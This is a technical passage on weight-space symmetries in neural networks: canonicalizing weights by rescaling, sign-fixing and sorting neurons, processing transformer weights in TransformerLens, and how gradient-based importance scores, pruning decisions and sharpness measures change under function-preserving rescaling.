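Goldfeder and colleagues combine these steps into one procedure. It changes the columns of every weight matrix except the last, whose columns belong to the network's outputs:

1. Divide each column by its L2 norm (the ordinary length), and multiply the matching row of the next matrix by the same number.
2. If a column has a negative sum, flip its signs and those of the matching row in the next matrix.
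3. Sort the columns by L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values, and reorder the rows of the next matrix to match.

The description omits biases for brevity. In a network with biases, each bias must be divided, flipped and moved along with the neuron's column.

The first step applies only to activations that allow rescaling, and the second only to odd activations. Goldfeder and colleagues state the condition for the first step as piecewise linearity, which is slightly too broad. ReLU6, which caps ReLU's output at 6, is piecewise linear, but doubling its input doesn't always double its output. The activation has to satisfy f(cz) = c·f(z) for every c > 0, as ReLU and LeakyReLU do. Any odd function with this property is linear, so no nonlinear activation needs both steps.

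For the example network, the first and third steps give the following values.

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Bias | Outgoing weight | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.60, 0.80) | −0.20 | 5 | 1.40 |
| B | (−0.41, 0.91) | 0.41 | 9.85 | 1.32 |
| C | (1, 0) | 0 | 10.5 | 1 |

Sorting by the L1 norm, largest first, gives the order A, B, C. For a column with Euclidean length 1, the L1 norm measures how evenly the weights are spread. It ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to √n, when all n weights have the same size.

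To compare two networks, Goldfeder and colleagues put both into this form and add up the L2 distances between corresponding weight matrices. They note that the total is always zero for equivalent networks, but that for networks that are only similar, a different ordering of the neurons may give a smaller distance.

The L1 key makes this problem worse in wide layers. If a layer has 784 inputs and its weights look like random normal numbers, the L1 norms of the unit-length columns cluster around 22.3 with a standard deviation of only 0.21. With 128 neurons, neighbouring keys in the middle of the range are about 0.004 apart on average, so a tiny change to the weights is enough to reorder some neurons.

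### When a small change swaps two neurons

Suppose two neurons have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1.01), and we sort by norm with the largest first. The norms are 1 and 1.01, so the sorted list is

(0, 1.01), (1, 0).

Now change the first neuron to (1.02, 0). Its norm is now the larger one, and the sorted list becomes

(1.02, 0), (0, 1.01).

Before sorting, the two networks were 0.02 apart. After sorting, their distance is

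√(1.02² + 1.01² + 1² + 1.01²) ≈ 2.02,

about a hundred times as much. Both networks still contain nearly the same two neurons, but the comparison now pairs each neuron with the wrong partner. If the outgoing weights also differ, swapping them adds to the distance.

If two neurons with weight vectors u and v have equal sort keys, an arbitrarily small change in the weights can swap them, and the sorted list then jumps by √2·‖u − v‖. The jump is harmless if the neurons are nearly identical, but it is large if different neurons have similar keys, which is bound to happen when a single number summarizes hundreds of weights.

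A change in one neuron's sort key can also shift many other neurons. If the key rises past those of 100 others, each of them moves by one place, and comparing neurons by position then mismatches all 101.

Changing a neuron's incoming weights by a vector of length ε changes their norm by at most ε. If neighbouring norms are all more than 2ε apart, changes of this size cannot alter the neurons' order. In the example, the gap was 0.01 and the change was 0.02, so the order was not guaranteed to stay the same.

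*Find the Lady* (2023) reports a similar problem in restoring the order of shuffled neurons. One method learned an input for which the neurons' outputs gave their ranking, but small changes to the model easily disrupted that ranking. Comparing whole weight vectors by cosine similarity recovered the original positions.

### Why every ordering rule has jumps

A better key can make jumps rarer but can't eliminate them. To see why, place two neurons at opposite points of a circle, with incoming weights

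(cos t, sin t) and (−cos t, −sin t),

and let t increase smoothly from 0 to 180 degrees. The neurons start at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and end with their positions exchanged. They are always a distance of 2 apart, so they never become hard to tell apart.

At every moment, an ordering rule either keeps the two neurons in their current order or swaps them. The starting and final lists contain the same two neurons in opposite orders, so to give the same result for both, the rule must keep the order at one end and swap it at the other. Somewhere in between, the rule switches, and the canonical form jumps by 2√2 ≈ 2.83 even though the weights change smoothly.

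Dym and colleagues prove a general version of this for any finite group that acts continuously on a space. No canonical form is continuous if the points that every non-identity member of the group moves form a connected set, meaning that a continuous path within the set joins any two of them. For reordering, these points are the lists in which all vectors are different.

This condition holds for lists of two or more vectors with at least two entries each, but not for lists of plain numbers, because two numbers can't swap places on a line without becoming equal at some point. Almost every hidden layer meets the condition, since even a neuron with one input and one output has two weights if its vector includes the outgoing weight.

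Dym and colleagues also show that any rule for choosing between a weight vector and its negative must be discontinuous if the vector has two or more entries. This is the one-dimensional case of their theorem on rotations and reflections. Smoothly rotating the vector by 180 degrees turns it into its negative, so the rule must switch its choice of sign somewhere along the way.

The theorem allows a rule to be continuous on a smaller set of weights, so Dayan and colleagues exclude every network in which two neurons of the same hidden layer have equal biases. Sorting by bias is continuous on the remaining set, because a small enough change can't alter the order. Excluding the ties divides the space into separate pieces, one for each ordering of the biases. But two networks on opposite sides of a tie can still be very close in weights and far apart after sorting.

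Another way to restore continuity is to use several orders at once. Dym and colleagues sort the vectors along many different directions and weight each resulting order in proportion to the smallest gap between neighbouring keys. An order's weight falls to zero as two neighbouring keys become equal, so there is no jump when the order changes. This gives a weighted collection of orders to average over rather than a single canonical form. The number of directions needed is roughly the number of vectors times their dimension, or about 2.4 million for a layer with 3,072 neurons and 768 incoming weights each.

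### Sort order during training

How often the sorted order changes in practice depends on the network and on the learning rate. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* tested this in 2023 by computing, at each training step, the permutation that sorts a network's neurons by their largest weight. It then compared the permutations from successive steps using Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree:

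τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order)/(all pairs).

Identical rankings have τ = 1 and reversed ones have τ = −1. Four neurons form six pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. In a layer of 128 neurons, the same swap lowers τ by about 0.0002.

The smaller network had 392 parameters and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its neuron order rarely changed, and the changes clustered around a few unstable points, which the paper attributes to using the largest weight as the key. The other keys the researchers tried seemed even less stable. The larger network was a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained for 75 epochs on CIFAR-100. Its order changed often while the learning rate was high and became more stable after the rate fell at epochs 25 and 50. Neither network's order changed much in the last part of training.

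The experiment doesn't show that neurons exchanged roles. A neuron whose key barely passes another's changes the ranking just as much as one whose weights change completely. ResNet-18 also has many more channels per layer, so more of its keys lie close together. τ compares successive steps, so the ranking can change a lot over thousands of steps even if τ stays near 1 at every step.

It's better to apply one permutation to all the checkpoints from a training run than to sort each checkpoint separately. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights but never moves them to another column, so neuron 17 at one step is still neuron 17 at the next. The permutation can come from sorting the final checkpoint.

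### Where sorting is enough

Sorting works well for finding exact duplicates in a collection of models. Each network needs sorting only once, whereas comparing 1,000 networks in pairs would take 499,500 alignments. One can also compute a hash (a short code derived from the data) from each sorted network and look for matching codes.

Hashing requires the sorted weights to agree in every bit. Reordering neurons introduces no rounding errors, but adding the same squared weights in a different order can change the last digit of a norm, and with it the ranking of two nearly tied neurons. Sorting from the first layer upwards prevents this because each norm then adds its terms in a fixed order. Sorting by the bias or the largest weight also prevents it, because neither requires arithmetic. Rescaling does introduce rounding errors, so duplicates that differ in scale must be compared with a small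 tolerance, and nearly tied neurons can again end up in different orders.

Sorting is also enough for calculations over all possible weight settings. Bayesian methods average predictions over many weight settings. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* proves that the average over all weights equals the integral over sorted weights times the number of orderings. Ties have probability zero, so they don't affect this result.

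A proof can rule out near-ties by restricting the weights. Dayan and colleagues study weight-space networks, which take another network's weights as input, for example to predict its accuracy. They prove that such networks can approximate any continuous function of the weights that doesn't depend on neuron order, as long as the input weights lie in a closed and bounded set where no two neurons in the same hidden layer have equal biases. They sort the neurons in each hidden layer by bias and pass the sorted weights to an ordinary network. Because the set is closed and bounded, the gap between biases in a layer never falls below some positive minimum, so the sorted weights vary continuously with the input weights.

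Sorting helps learned models that take unordered data as input, but averaging over several orders can work better. Dym and colleagues trained a network to recognize digits from 100 points listed in random order. Accuracy was 25.5 percent without sorting and 85.6 percent when the points were sorted by their horizontal coordinate. Averaging over 25 orders drawn from the weighted collection raised accuracy to between 88.4 and 88.7 percent. The gains may differ for neurons with hundreds of weights, since each of these points had only two coordinates.

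Sorting is not enough for measuring how far apart two similar networks are, or for averaging their weights. Fine-tuning, added noise and quantization all change the keys slightly, and separately trained networks differ much more. These tasks call for matching neurons directly. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) does this using each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together. Goldfeder and colleagues replaced their sorting step with matching for networks that were close but not identical, and found the distances much more stable, especially in larger networks.

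## Applying the steps in order and checking the result

Folding, centering, balancing and sorting each use weights that an earlier step may have changed, so they only give a canonical form in the right order. The full procedure for a transformer is:

1. Copy the weights in high precision (32-bit or, better, 64-bit floating point) and leave the original model untouched.
2. If the embedding and the unembedding share one matrix, give each its own copy.
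3. Fold every normalization layer. Add βW to the biases of the linear layers that follow, multiply γ into their weights, then set β to 0 and γ to 1.
4. Center W_U, unless the model caps its logits, and move any value biases into the output bias. In a LayerNorm model, also center the reading and writing weights, and move the average position vector into the token embeddings.
5. Balance every pair of weights that allows it, after dealing with neurons that have only zero weights on one side. Apply a sign rule wherever the signs are still free.
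6. Sort the neurons in each feed-forward layer and the heads in each attention layer, using a key with a tie-breaker.
7. Check the result against the original model.

Attention heads can be sorted by the norm of W_VW_O, because a change of basis inside a head doesn't affect this norm. Heads that share a value matrix must stay together as a group.

Few models need every part of the procedure. The table compares GPT-2 Small with Llama 3 8B.

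| Step | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untie | Needed | Not needed |
| Fold | Gains and shifts | Gains |
| Center | Reading weights, writing weights, position vectors, value biases, W_U | W_U |
| Balance | Attention heads | Attention heads, up and down weights |
| Sort | Neurons and heads | Neurons, groups of heads, and heads within each group |

### Why the order matters

Suppose a ReLU neuron takes its input from a LayerNorm with gain (2, 1, 1) and no shift. Its incoming weights are (1, 2, 3) and its outgoing weights are (4, 1, 1). An equivalent network has gain (1, 2, 3) and incoming weights (2, 1, 1). The table gives the neuron's final incoming and outgoing norms after applying the same steps in two different orders.

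| Starting network | Balance, then fold and center | Fold and center, then balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (2, 1, 1), incoming weights (1, 2, 3) | 0.87 and 2.30 | 1.41 and 1.41 |
| Gain (1, 2, 3), incoming weights (2, 1, 1) | 1.07 and 1.86 | 1.41 and 1.41 |

If balancing is done first, it uses incoming norms of 3.74 and 2.45, which depend on how training happened to split the scale between the gain and the weights. Folding and centering then change the norms, so the neuron ends up unbalanced and the two networks still have different weights.

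Sorting has to come after balancing because rescaling changes most sort keys. Sorting doesn't change any norm or mean, so the earlier steps don't have to be repeated.

The order of some steps doesn't matter. One can move the value biases before or after centering the writing weights, because

(b_O + Σ_h b_V,hW_O,h)M = b_OM + Σ_h b_V,h(W_O,hM).

### The freedom that remains

The procedure leaves the rotation of the residual stream unspecified. In GPT-2 Small, where rotations must keep the all-ones direction fixed, the rotation has 767 × 766/2 = 293,761 free parameters. Dead and duplicate neurons can still make equivalent networks look different, and equal singular values leave part of a head's basis undetermined.

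The default processing in TransformerLens folds and centers, but it doesn't balance or sort, and it keeps the basis each attention head had after training, so it produces a simpler equivalent model rather than a canonical form.

### Three checks

The first check runs the original and processed models on the same texts and records the largest difference in any token's log-probability. It uses log-probabilities rather than logits because centering W_U shifts the logits. The difference in average loss can be small even when a few tokens have large errors, and comparing only the most likely token misses small errors. Each text must contain more than one token, because with a single token the attention weight is always 1 and an error in the query or key matrix wouldn't change the output.

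The second check applies the whole procedure again to its own result. The weights should stay the same, apart from rounding.

The third is a scrambling test. It applies random function-preserving reparameterizations to the original model, runs the procedure on both the original and the scrambled copy, and compares the resulting weights. For a ReLU transformer with LayerNorm, one can scramble the weights as follows:

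- Split each gain differently between γ and the weights that read from it.
- Add a random constant to each column of the folded reading weights and to each row of the writing weights.
- Add one random vector to every column of W_U.
- Rescale each neuron, and change the basis inside each attention head.
- Shuffle the neurons and heads.

The scramble should include only changes the procedure is meant to remove, so it must not rotate the residual stream. Scale factors that are powers of two, such as 1/4 or 2, introduce no rounding error. Checking that the scrambled copy still gives the original log-probabilities is also useful, because a mistake in the scramble would look like a mistake in the procedure.

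Each check misses some errors, as the table shows.

| Error | Log-probabilities match | Second run changes nothing | Scrambled copy gives the same weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting to center the reading weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Balancing before folding | Yes | No | No |
| Centering the writing weights of an RMSNorm model | No | Yes | Yes |

If the scrambling test fails for only a few neurons, their sort keys may be so close that rounding error alone can change the neurons' order. Comparing the keys will show whether they are that close.

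If the log-probabilities don't match, repeating the comparison after each step shows which step introduced the error. TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.benchmarks.granular_weight_processing` module automates this by testing each step alone and then in combination.

Repeating the comparison in 64-bit precision distinguishes programming errors from rounding. A 64-bit number has 29 more significant binary digits than a 32-bit one, so rounding differences should shrink by a factor of roughly 500 million, and a difference that stays the same is a programming error.

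### Rounding in half precision

Many models store their weights in bfloat16, which has 8 significant binary digits. The product of two such numbers has at most 16, and a 32-bit float can hold 24, so multiplying γ into W in 32-bit precision is normally exact. Converting the product back to bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4 percent. For example, 1.5 × 1.0078125 is 1.51171875, which is halfway between two neighbouring bfloat16 numbers, so rounding it either way changes it by about 0.26 percent.

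It's therefore best to keep the processed weights in high precision as well. A compression tool described in the documentation of vLLM, a library for running language models, converts embeddings to a set precision before subtracting their means, then converts the result back to the original format. This makes the subtraction more accurate, but the final conversion still rounds the result. TransformerLens prints a warning when the user asks for folding in reduced precision, and recommends loading the model without any processing.

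Half-precision outputs can differ even when the weights are identical. In the forum thread *Why do the value of logits change depending on whether samples are batched or not?*, a user found that Llama 3 8B Instruct gave different logits for the same prompt when several copies of the prompt were batched together. The difference disappeared in 32-bit precision. This is only one user's report, but the test is easy to repeat and gives a baseline. If converting the weights to standard form changes the log-probabilities no more than changing the batch size does, rounding is enough to explain the change.

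### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces a feed-forward layer with several alternatives called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. If two experts score 1.000 and 1.001 and only one can be used, an error of 0.002 in one score can send the token to the other expert. The layer's output then changes abruptly, and so does the input to every later layer.

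TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in half precision, the error in the logits of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model from Mistral AI, had a standard deviation of about 0.002 relative to the default model. It recommends skipping the weight processing or using higher precision. A standard deviation can be small even if a few tokens change a lot, so a better test is to record which experts each token uses in both models and report the log-probability differences separately for tokens whose experts changed.

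The older loader in TransformerLens skips folding for mixture-of-experts models, with a warning that the normalization weights "can't be folded". This is a software limitation. The router and all the experts read the same normalized vector, so multiplying the normalization weights γ into the router's weights and every expert's reading weights preserves the function. Anyone who loads such a model with folding switched on should check whether γ is still in the normalization layers.

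### The new default in TransformerLens

Version 2 of TransformerLens folded and centered the weights whenever it loaded a model. Version 3 added a loader, `TransformerBridge`, which keeps the original weights from Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. Larson (2026) announced the change in *TransformerLens 3.0* on April 17. The new loader runs Hugging Face's implementation of each model, while the older one, `HookedTransformer`, rebuilt every architecture inside the library.

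Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading restores the old processing. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* lists the flags below. The last column gives each step's exact effect, ignoring rounding.

| Flag | Default | Effect | Changes the logits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fold_ln` | On | Folds the normalization gains and shifts | No |
| `center_writing_weights` | On | Centers the writing weights | No |
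| `center_unembed` | On | Centers W_U | Yes, all by the same amount at each position |
| `fold_value_biases` | On | Moves value biases into the output bias | No |
| `refactor_factored_attn_matrices` | Off | Rewrites each head's weights using the SVD | Not in models without rotary embeddings |
| `no_processing` | Off | Turns off all the steps above | No |

The `disable_warnings` flag only hides messages. The `no_processing` option still enables the old names for the points where researchers read or change activations, so older code can run on the original weights.

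An older script that switches to the new loader without enabling compatibility mode will still run, but it will analyze different weights. For example, if it multiplies normalized residual vectors by W_U and relies on the final gain being folded into W_U, its results will now lack that gain. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* includes a warning about this for the function that looks up tokens' unembedding vectors.

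A researcher reproducing older work with the new loader should enable compatibility mode immediately after loading and pass any flags that the original script changed. If that script used `from_pretrained_no_processing`, the weights should stay unprocessed.

The version number isn't enough to identify the weights, because version 3 still includes `HookedTransformer`, which processes them by default. TransformerLens directs new projects to `TransformerBridge`, and Larson intends to remove `HookedTransformer` in the next major version. According to TransformerLens' *Contributing*, the project has suspended the acceptance tests for `HookedTransformer`, so changes to it are "essentially untested" at that level. Some releases within version 1 also broke compatibility with earlier ones, as TransformerLens acknowledged when announcing version 2. The safest way to reproduce earlier work is to install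 the exact version it used.

### Two statements in the documentation

With the default settings, compatibility mode changes the logits because it centers W_U. Folding changes the weights but not the logits. The compatibility-mode page advises against processing when logits must match Hugging Face's, which is right for the default settings, but it wrongly attributes the mismatch to folding ("Folding changes weights; logits will not match HF"). The page's own list of flags describes folding as mathematically equivalent. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode(center_unembed=False)` should give the original logits, apart from rounding.

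Repeating the centering subtractions changes nothing, because the first run leaves a mean of zero. In matrix form, M² = M. Moving the value biases a second time is also harmless if the first run set them to zero. The same page still warns against enabling the mode twice because this "re-runs the centering subtractions".

Folding twice could make the weights wrong if a program didn't reset the gain after the first run. With a gain of 2 and a weight of 3, the first run would give 6 and the second would give 12. Setting the gain γ to 1 after the first run prevents this. `HookedTransformer` also skips the step if the stored model contains no normalization weights, because someone may already have folded them. The warning is still reasonable, since a second call has no benefit and any mistake overwrites the loaded weights, which can then be recovered only by reloading the model.

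### What a paper should report

A paper that analyzes processed weights should list the processing steps in order, the precision of the calculation and of the stored result, and the library version. For TransformerLens, it should also name the loader and any non-default flags, because the library can now load the same model with or without its gains folded.

For steps outside the library, the paper needs to give the rule itself, including whether the bias counts towards a neuron's norm in balancing, and the key, direction and tie-breaker used in sorting. A sufficient description for GPT-2 Small might read: "We loaded the model with `TransformerBridge` in TransformerLens 3.0, using 32-bit precision, and enabled compatibility mode with its default flags. We then sorted each feed-forward layer's neurons by incoming norm, largest first, and broke ties by bias." Readers can check their own copy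 of the weights if the paper also reports the largest log-probability difference from the original model and the texts used to measure it.

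## Which importance scores, norms and sharpness measures change

Researchers calculate scores from a network's weights, activations or gradients to decide which parts to remove, or to predict how well the network will do on new data. If two weight settings compute the same function but get different scores, the score depends on more than the function.

This argument applies to claims about the function a network computes, such as "this attention head matters most to the model's predictions". Such a claim must be true of every equivalent network or of none. Other questions are about the particular weights. Rounding error depends on the size of the stored numbers, and the next gradient step depends on how a neuron's strength is split between its incoming and outgoing weights, so anyone about to quantize or fine-tune a model should measure its actual weights.

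Training is more likely to reach some members of an orbit than others. If weight decay brings every network in a collection close to balance, a score that depends on scale may still rank those networks correctly, but this has to be tested by experiment.

### One neuron at two scales

The table describes a ReLU neuron with one input x, incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, so the output is ReLU(xw)a. The input x is 1 or 3 equally often. The gradients are for x = 1, where the target is 1, the output is 2 and the loss is half the squared error.

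| Quantity | w = 2, a = 1 | w = 20, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight w | 2 | 20 |
| Variance of the activation | 4 | 400 |
| Gradient for w | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient for a | 2 | 20 |
| w × a | 2 | 2 |
| Variance × a² | 4 | 4 |
| w × gradient for w | 2 | 2 |

Multiplying w by λ and dividing a by λ multiplies the activation by λ, its variance by λ² and the gradient for w by 1/λ. Combining quantities so that the powers of λ cancel gives an invariant, as in the last three rows.

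### Weight magnitude and layer norms

Rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change the product of its incoming and outgoing norms. A single weight between two hidden neurons is harder to correct, because rescaling either neuron changes it. The rescaling factors cancel only in the product of all the weights along a complete path from an input to an output, where each hidden neuron's factor multiplies one weight and divides the next. The path norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of these products over all paths. For a fully connected network without biases, one can compute the sum in a single forward pass by squaring every weight, feeding in a vector of ones and adding up the outputs.

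Scaling a whole layer up and the next one down by the same factor changes the norm of each layer but not the product of the two norms. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the product of the layers' spectral norms as scale-invariant. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The listing is correct for scaling whole layers, but not for scaling neurons separately. For example, if W₁ and W₂ are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, each has spectral norm 1. Scaling the first hidden neuron by 10 gives W₁ = diag(10, 1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 1), with spectral norms 10 and 1. The product rises from 1 to 10, while the path norm stays at √2.

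For an attention head, the invariant norms are those of W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O.

### Activation variance

Variance-based pruning removes the neurons whose activations vary least, since replacing a nearly constant neuron with a constant should change the network's output little. It multiplies each removed neuron's mean activation by the neuron's outgoing weights and adds the result to the next layer's bias.

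But the cost also depends on the outgoing weights. Replacing an activation h by its mean h̄ changes the input of the next layer by (h − h̄)w_out, and the average squared length of this change is

Var(h)·‖w_out‖².

Rescaling the neuron multiplies the first factor by λ² and divides the second by λ², so their product does not change. Asiaee (2026) proves this in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* and proposes the product as a pruning score. If the neuron feeds directly into the logits, the score equals the mean squared change in the logits from removing only that neuron.

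To test both scores on the last hidden layer of two image classifiers, Asiaee multiplied each neuron's activation by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, divided its outgoing weights by the same factor, and compared which half of the neurons each score kept before and after. The measure was Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in at least one. Two random halves have an overlap of about 1/3. For the smaller classifier, with 256 neurons, the overlap was 0.346 for variance, 0.359 for weight magnitude and 1.000 for the invariant product. With factors between 0.1 and 10, the overlap for variance was still only 0.371.

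The advantage nearly disappears if nobody has rescaled the network. On a 56-layer classifier for CIFAR-100, keeping half of the 64 channels without further training gave 53.4 percent accuracy with the invariant score and 52.6 percent with variance. Fine-tuning can completely hide the effect of the choice of score. Asiaee also pruned a feed-forward layer of DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and trained the model for ten more epochs. All six methods finished within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62 percent, and the best result, 85.30 percent, came from removing neurons at random. Each result came from a single run, and DeiT-Tiny uses GELU, which doesn't allow this rescaling.

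### Gradient norms

A large gradient means a small change to the weights would change the loss a lot, so engineers often treat parts of a network with large gradients as important. But what counts as a small change depends on the scale of the weights.

Suppose we multiply a head's W_Q by c and divide its W_K by c. The gradient for W_Q is then divided by c and the gradient for W_K is multiplied by c. If g_Q and g_K are the original gradient norms, the joint gradient norm S of the head satisfies

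S² = g_Q²/c² + g_K²c².

We can make this as large as we like, as long as both gradients are nonzero. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim) uses this fact to prove that equivalent settings can produce any ranking of the heads. The proof goes through the heads from lowest to highest in the desired ranking and scales each until its score exceeds the previous head's. Any three heads can therefore become the "top three" without changing the network's predictions. The same is true of the channels in a SwiGLU layer. When heads share a key matrix, the result applies to whole groups of heads.

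The product g_Qg_K doesn't change under this scaling, and neither does the norm of each matrix times the norm of its gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's input depends only on the function and the loss, so it never changes. Some pruning methods use the derivative with respect to a multiplier on the head's whole output, which also stays the same because the scaling doesn't change that output.

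### An audit of gradient-based decisions

Kim then measured how much decisions actually change. Each audit had four steps:

1. Copy a trained model and rescale paired attention matrices by a different factor for each head.
2. Check that the copy gives the same outputs, and stop if it doesn't.
3. Compute the gradient scores of both models and compare the decisions based on them.
4. Repeat the comparison with a proposed remedy, such as balancing.

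The main set was 66 audits of single attention layers in text classifiers, on tasks from the GLUE benchmark. No predicted label changed in any audit. Yet in the median audit, the two copies' lists of the three heads with the largest gradients had only one head in common, and in some audits they had none.

| Decision | Raw gradients | Balanced weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three highest-scoring heads in a layer, median overlap | 1/3 | 1 |
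| Lowest-scoring 15 percent of heads in the model, median Jaccard overlap | 0.517 | 1 |
| Largest accuracy gap after pruning that 15 percent | 43.92 points | 0 points |

The gap of 43.92 points came from an ELECTRA text encoder trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Kim pruned 22 heads from each copy, and the two selections differed in only four. Pruning by the original trained model's gradients left 50.92 percent accuracy, which is close to guessing, while pruning by the rescaled copy's gradients left 94.84 percent. The selections had a Jaccard overlap of 18/26 ≈ 0.69, the highest among the 14 audits of whole models, so a high overlap between two rankings does not ensure that they lead to similar models.

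Recomputing the gradients between rounds of pruning didn't help. An iterative test removed the highest-scoring heads from a RoBERTa text encoder. The two final selections had an overlap of 0.244, and the final accuracies differed by 13.48 points. Balancing made the two pruning schedules identical.

Kim also looked at clipping, which private training uses to limit the influence of each training example. If an example's gradient norm exceeds a threshold, the algorithm scales the gradient down before adding noise. With the threshold at the original median norm, rescaling the weights changed whether the gradient was clipped for a median of 20.8 percent of examples, and for up to 50 percent. This result should be read differently from the one about heads, because the privacy guarantee depends on the size of the gradient that receives the noise, so the raw norm is the right thing to clip. The changes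 show that two networks computing the same function would train differently. They would be a measurement error only if someone treated clipping as a sign that an example is unusual for the function.

### How far the audit's results reach

The disagreement is probably smaller in models that no one has rescaled than these numbers suggest. The public checkpoints that Kim examined were already close to balance, and the factors needed to balance them change a gradient norm by at most about 20 percent. By contrast, the rescalings in the 66 audits raised the average head score by a factor of 1.98 to 3.52. The audits therefore show how rescaling can change a decision, and they are most relevant to models whose weights have been rescaled by a tool.

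Milder rescaling can also do harm. In 324 further audits of one small text encoder, the mean overlap of the top three heads was 0.787 with mild factors and 0.512 with aggressive ones. Pruning after a mild rescaling of the value and output matrices gave an accuracy gap of 17.89 points on one task and less than one point on another.

Balancing ensures that equivalent networks get the same pruning decision, but Kim notes that this decision can still harm accuracy. A more direct measure of a head's importance is how much removing it changes the output. This measure gave the same top three heads in all 66 audits, but it requires an extra run for every head. It also tests each head alone, so two heads that can substitute for each other may both look unimportant until they are removed together.

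Balancing a pair of matrices with a single factor doesn't undo a change of basis between them. For a LoRA adapter with product M = BA, Kim proves that how much M changes when one of the r coordinates between B and A is removed depends on the basis, so M alone doesn't determine a coordinate's importance. If M has rank r, the smallest possible change is M's smallest nonzero singular value, and the change has no upper limit.

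The pair as a whole does. Let Z be the gradient of the loss with respect to M, and let Π_B and Π_A be the projections onto the column space of B and the row space of A. Kim's invariant score is

‖Π_BZ + ZΠ_A − Π_BZΠ_A‖.

The score measures the part of Z that small changes to B and A can produce. A change of basis does not affect M, the two spaces or the score. Computing the score requires only finding the gradients of the two thin matrices and solving two small r × r systems.

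### Loss sharpness

The sharpness of a trained network is how quickly its loss rises when the weights change slightly. Common measures are the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. By 2017 many researchers suspected that networks at flat minima, where the loss rises slowly, do better on new data.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that most definitions of flatness can't explain why deep networks generalize. ReLU networks can be rescaled without changing their predictions, and the paper used this freedom to build equivalent models with arbitrarily sharp minima. These models do just as well on new data as the originals.

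Even in a network with one neuron, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, a measure of sharpness, can change while the function stays the same. Let the loss be ½(wa − 1)², with w and a positive. At any minimum, wa = 1 and the Hessian has rows (a², 1) and (1, w²), so its eigenvalues are 0 and w² + a². The larger eigenvalue is 2 for w = a = 1 and 100.01 for w = 10 and a = 0.1.

Measuring each change relative to the size of the weight solves this problem. Multiplying the Hessian on both sides by a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values gives a matrix whose four entries are all 1 at every minimum, so its largest eigenvalue is always 2. Cheng and colleagues use this "adaptive" Hessian. Rescaling individual neurons doesn't affect it, but it can still change under a general change of basis inside an attention head, which mixes weights instead of scaling them.

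Other invariant measures soon followed, including one in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reviews two later approaches. In 2022, Jang and colleagues built a measure from the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to changes in the weights. In 2023, Kristiadi and colleagues showed that invariance follows if one states an explicit rule for measuring distances between weight settings and transforms that rule along with the weights.

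Considering sharpness together with the norm of the weights can also help. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that simple rescalings that lower one often raise the other, so the combination is more robust than sharpness alone. Rescaling can still change the combination, however. In the one-neuron example, the trace of the Hessian and the squared norm of the weights are both w² + a², so unbalancing the neuron raises both.

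### Whether invariance improves prediction

An invariant measure gives equivalent networks the same value, but it may not predict performance on new data. For example, a measure that gives every network the same value is invariant, but it can't distinguish networks that perform well from those that perform poorly.

Theory gives no general reason to expect flatness to predict good generalization. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows that flatness provably implies good generalization for some two-layer ReLU networks, but that for others, some of the flattest solutions generalize badly. In one setting, training that minimized sharpness still found solutions that generalize well, even though equally flat solutions that generalize badly existed, so flatness alone cannot explain why training found the good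 ones.

More recent experiments are more encouraging, but they don't show that invariance alone is responsible. *Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025) measures how unevenly curvature is spread over directions. It divides the eigenvalues of one layer's Hessian by their sum and computes the Rényi entropy of the result, which is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal. Scaling the whole layer multiplies every eigenvalue by the same number, so dividing by the sum cancels the change. Scaling neurons separately can still change the entropy. If two neurons each have curvature 1, scaling the first by 10 reduces its curvature to 0.01, which makes the spectrum very uneven.

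Zhang and colleagues report that, on several image classifiers, their measure correlated more strongly with the gap between training and test loss than about seven alternatives did. But their measure, an entropy, has a free parameter, and they plotted results for the value that gave the highest correlation. They tuned two of the competing measures similarly, which makes the comparison fairer, but the correlations are probably higher than they would be for networks outside the test.

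Cheng and colleagues tested pairs of measures, one for sharpness and one for complexity. They trained collections of image classifiers with different hyperparameters and looked for pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity. They then counted how often that network had the larger gap between test and training loss. Guessing which network had the larger gap would be wrong about half the time. The table gives this contradiction rate when sharpness is measured by the trace of the adaptive Hessian.

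| Complexity measure | Rescaling that leaves it unchanged | ResNet-18 | Four architectures pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the centered logits on fixed data | Any that preserves the probabilities | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| Norm of all weights | None | 3.5% | 65.6% |
| Path norm | Each neuron separately | 15.1% | 70.1% |
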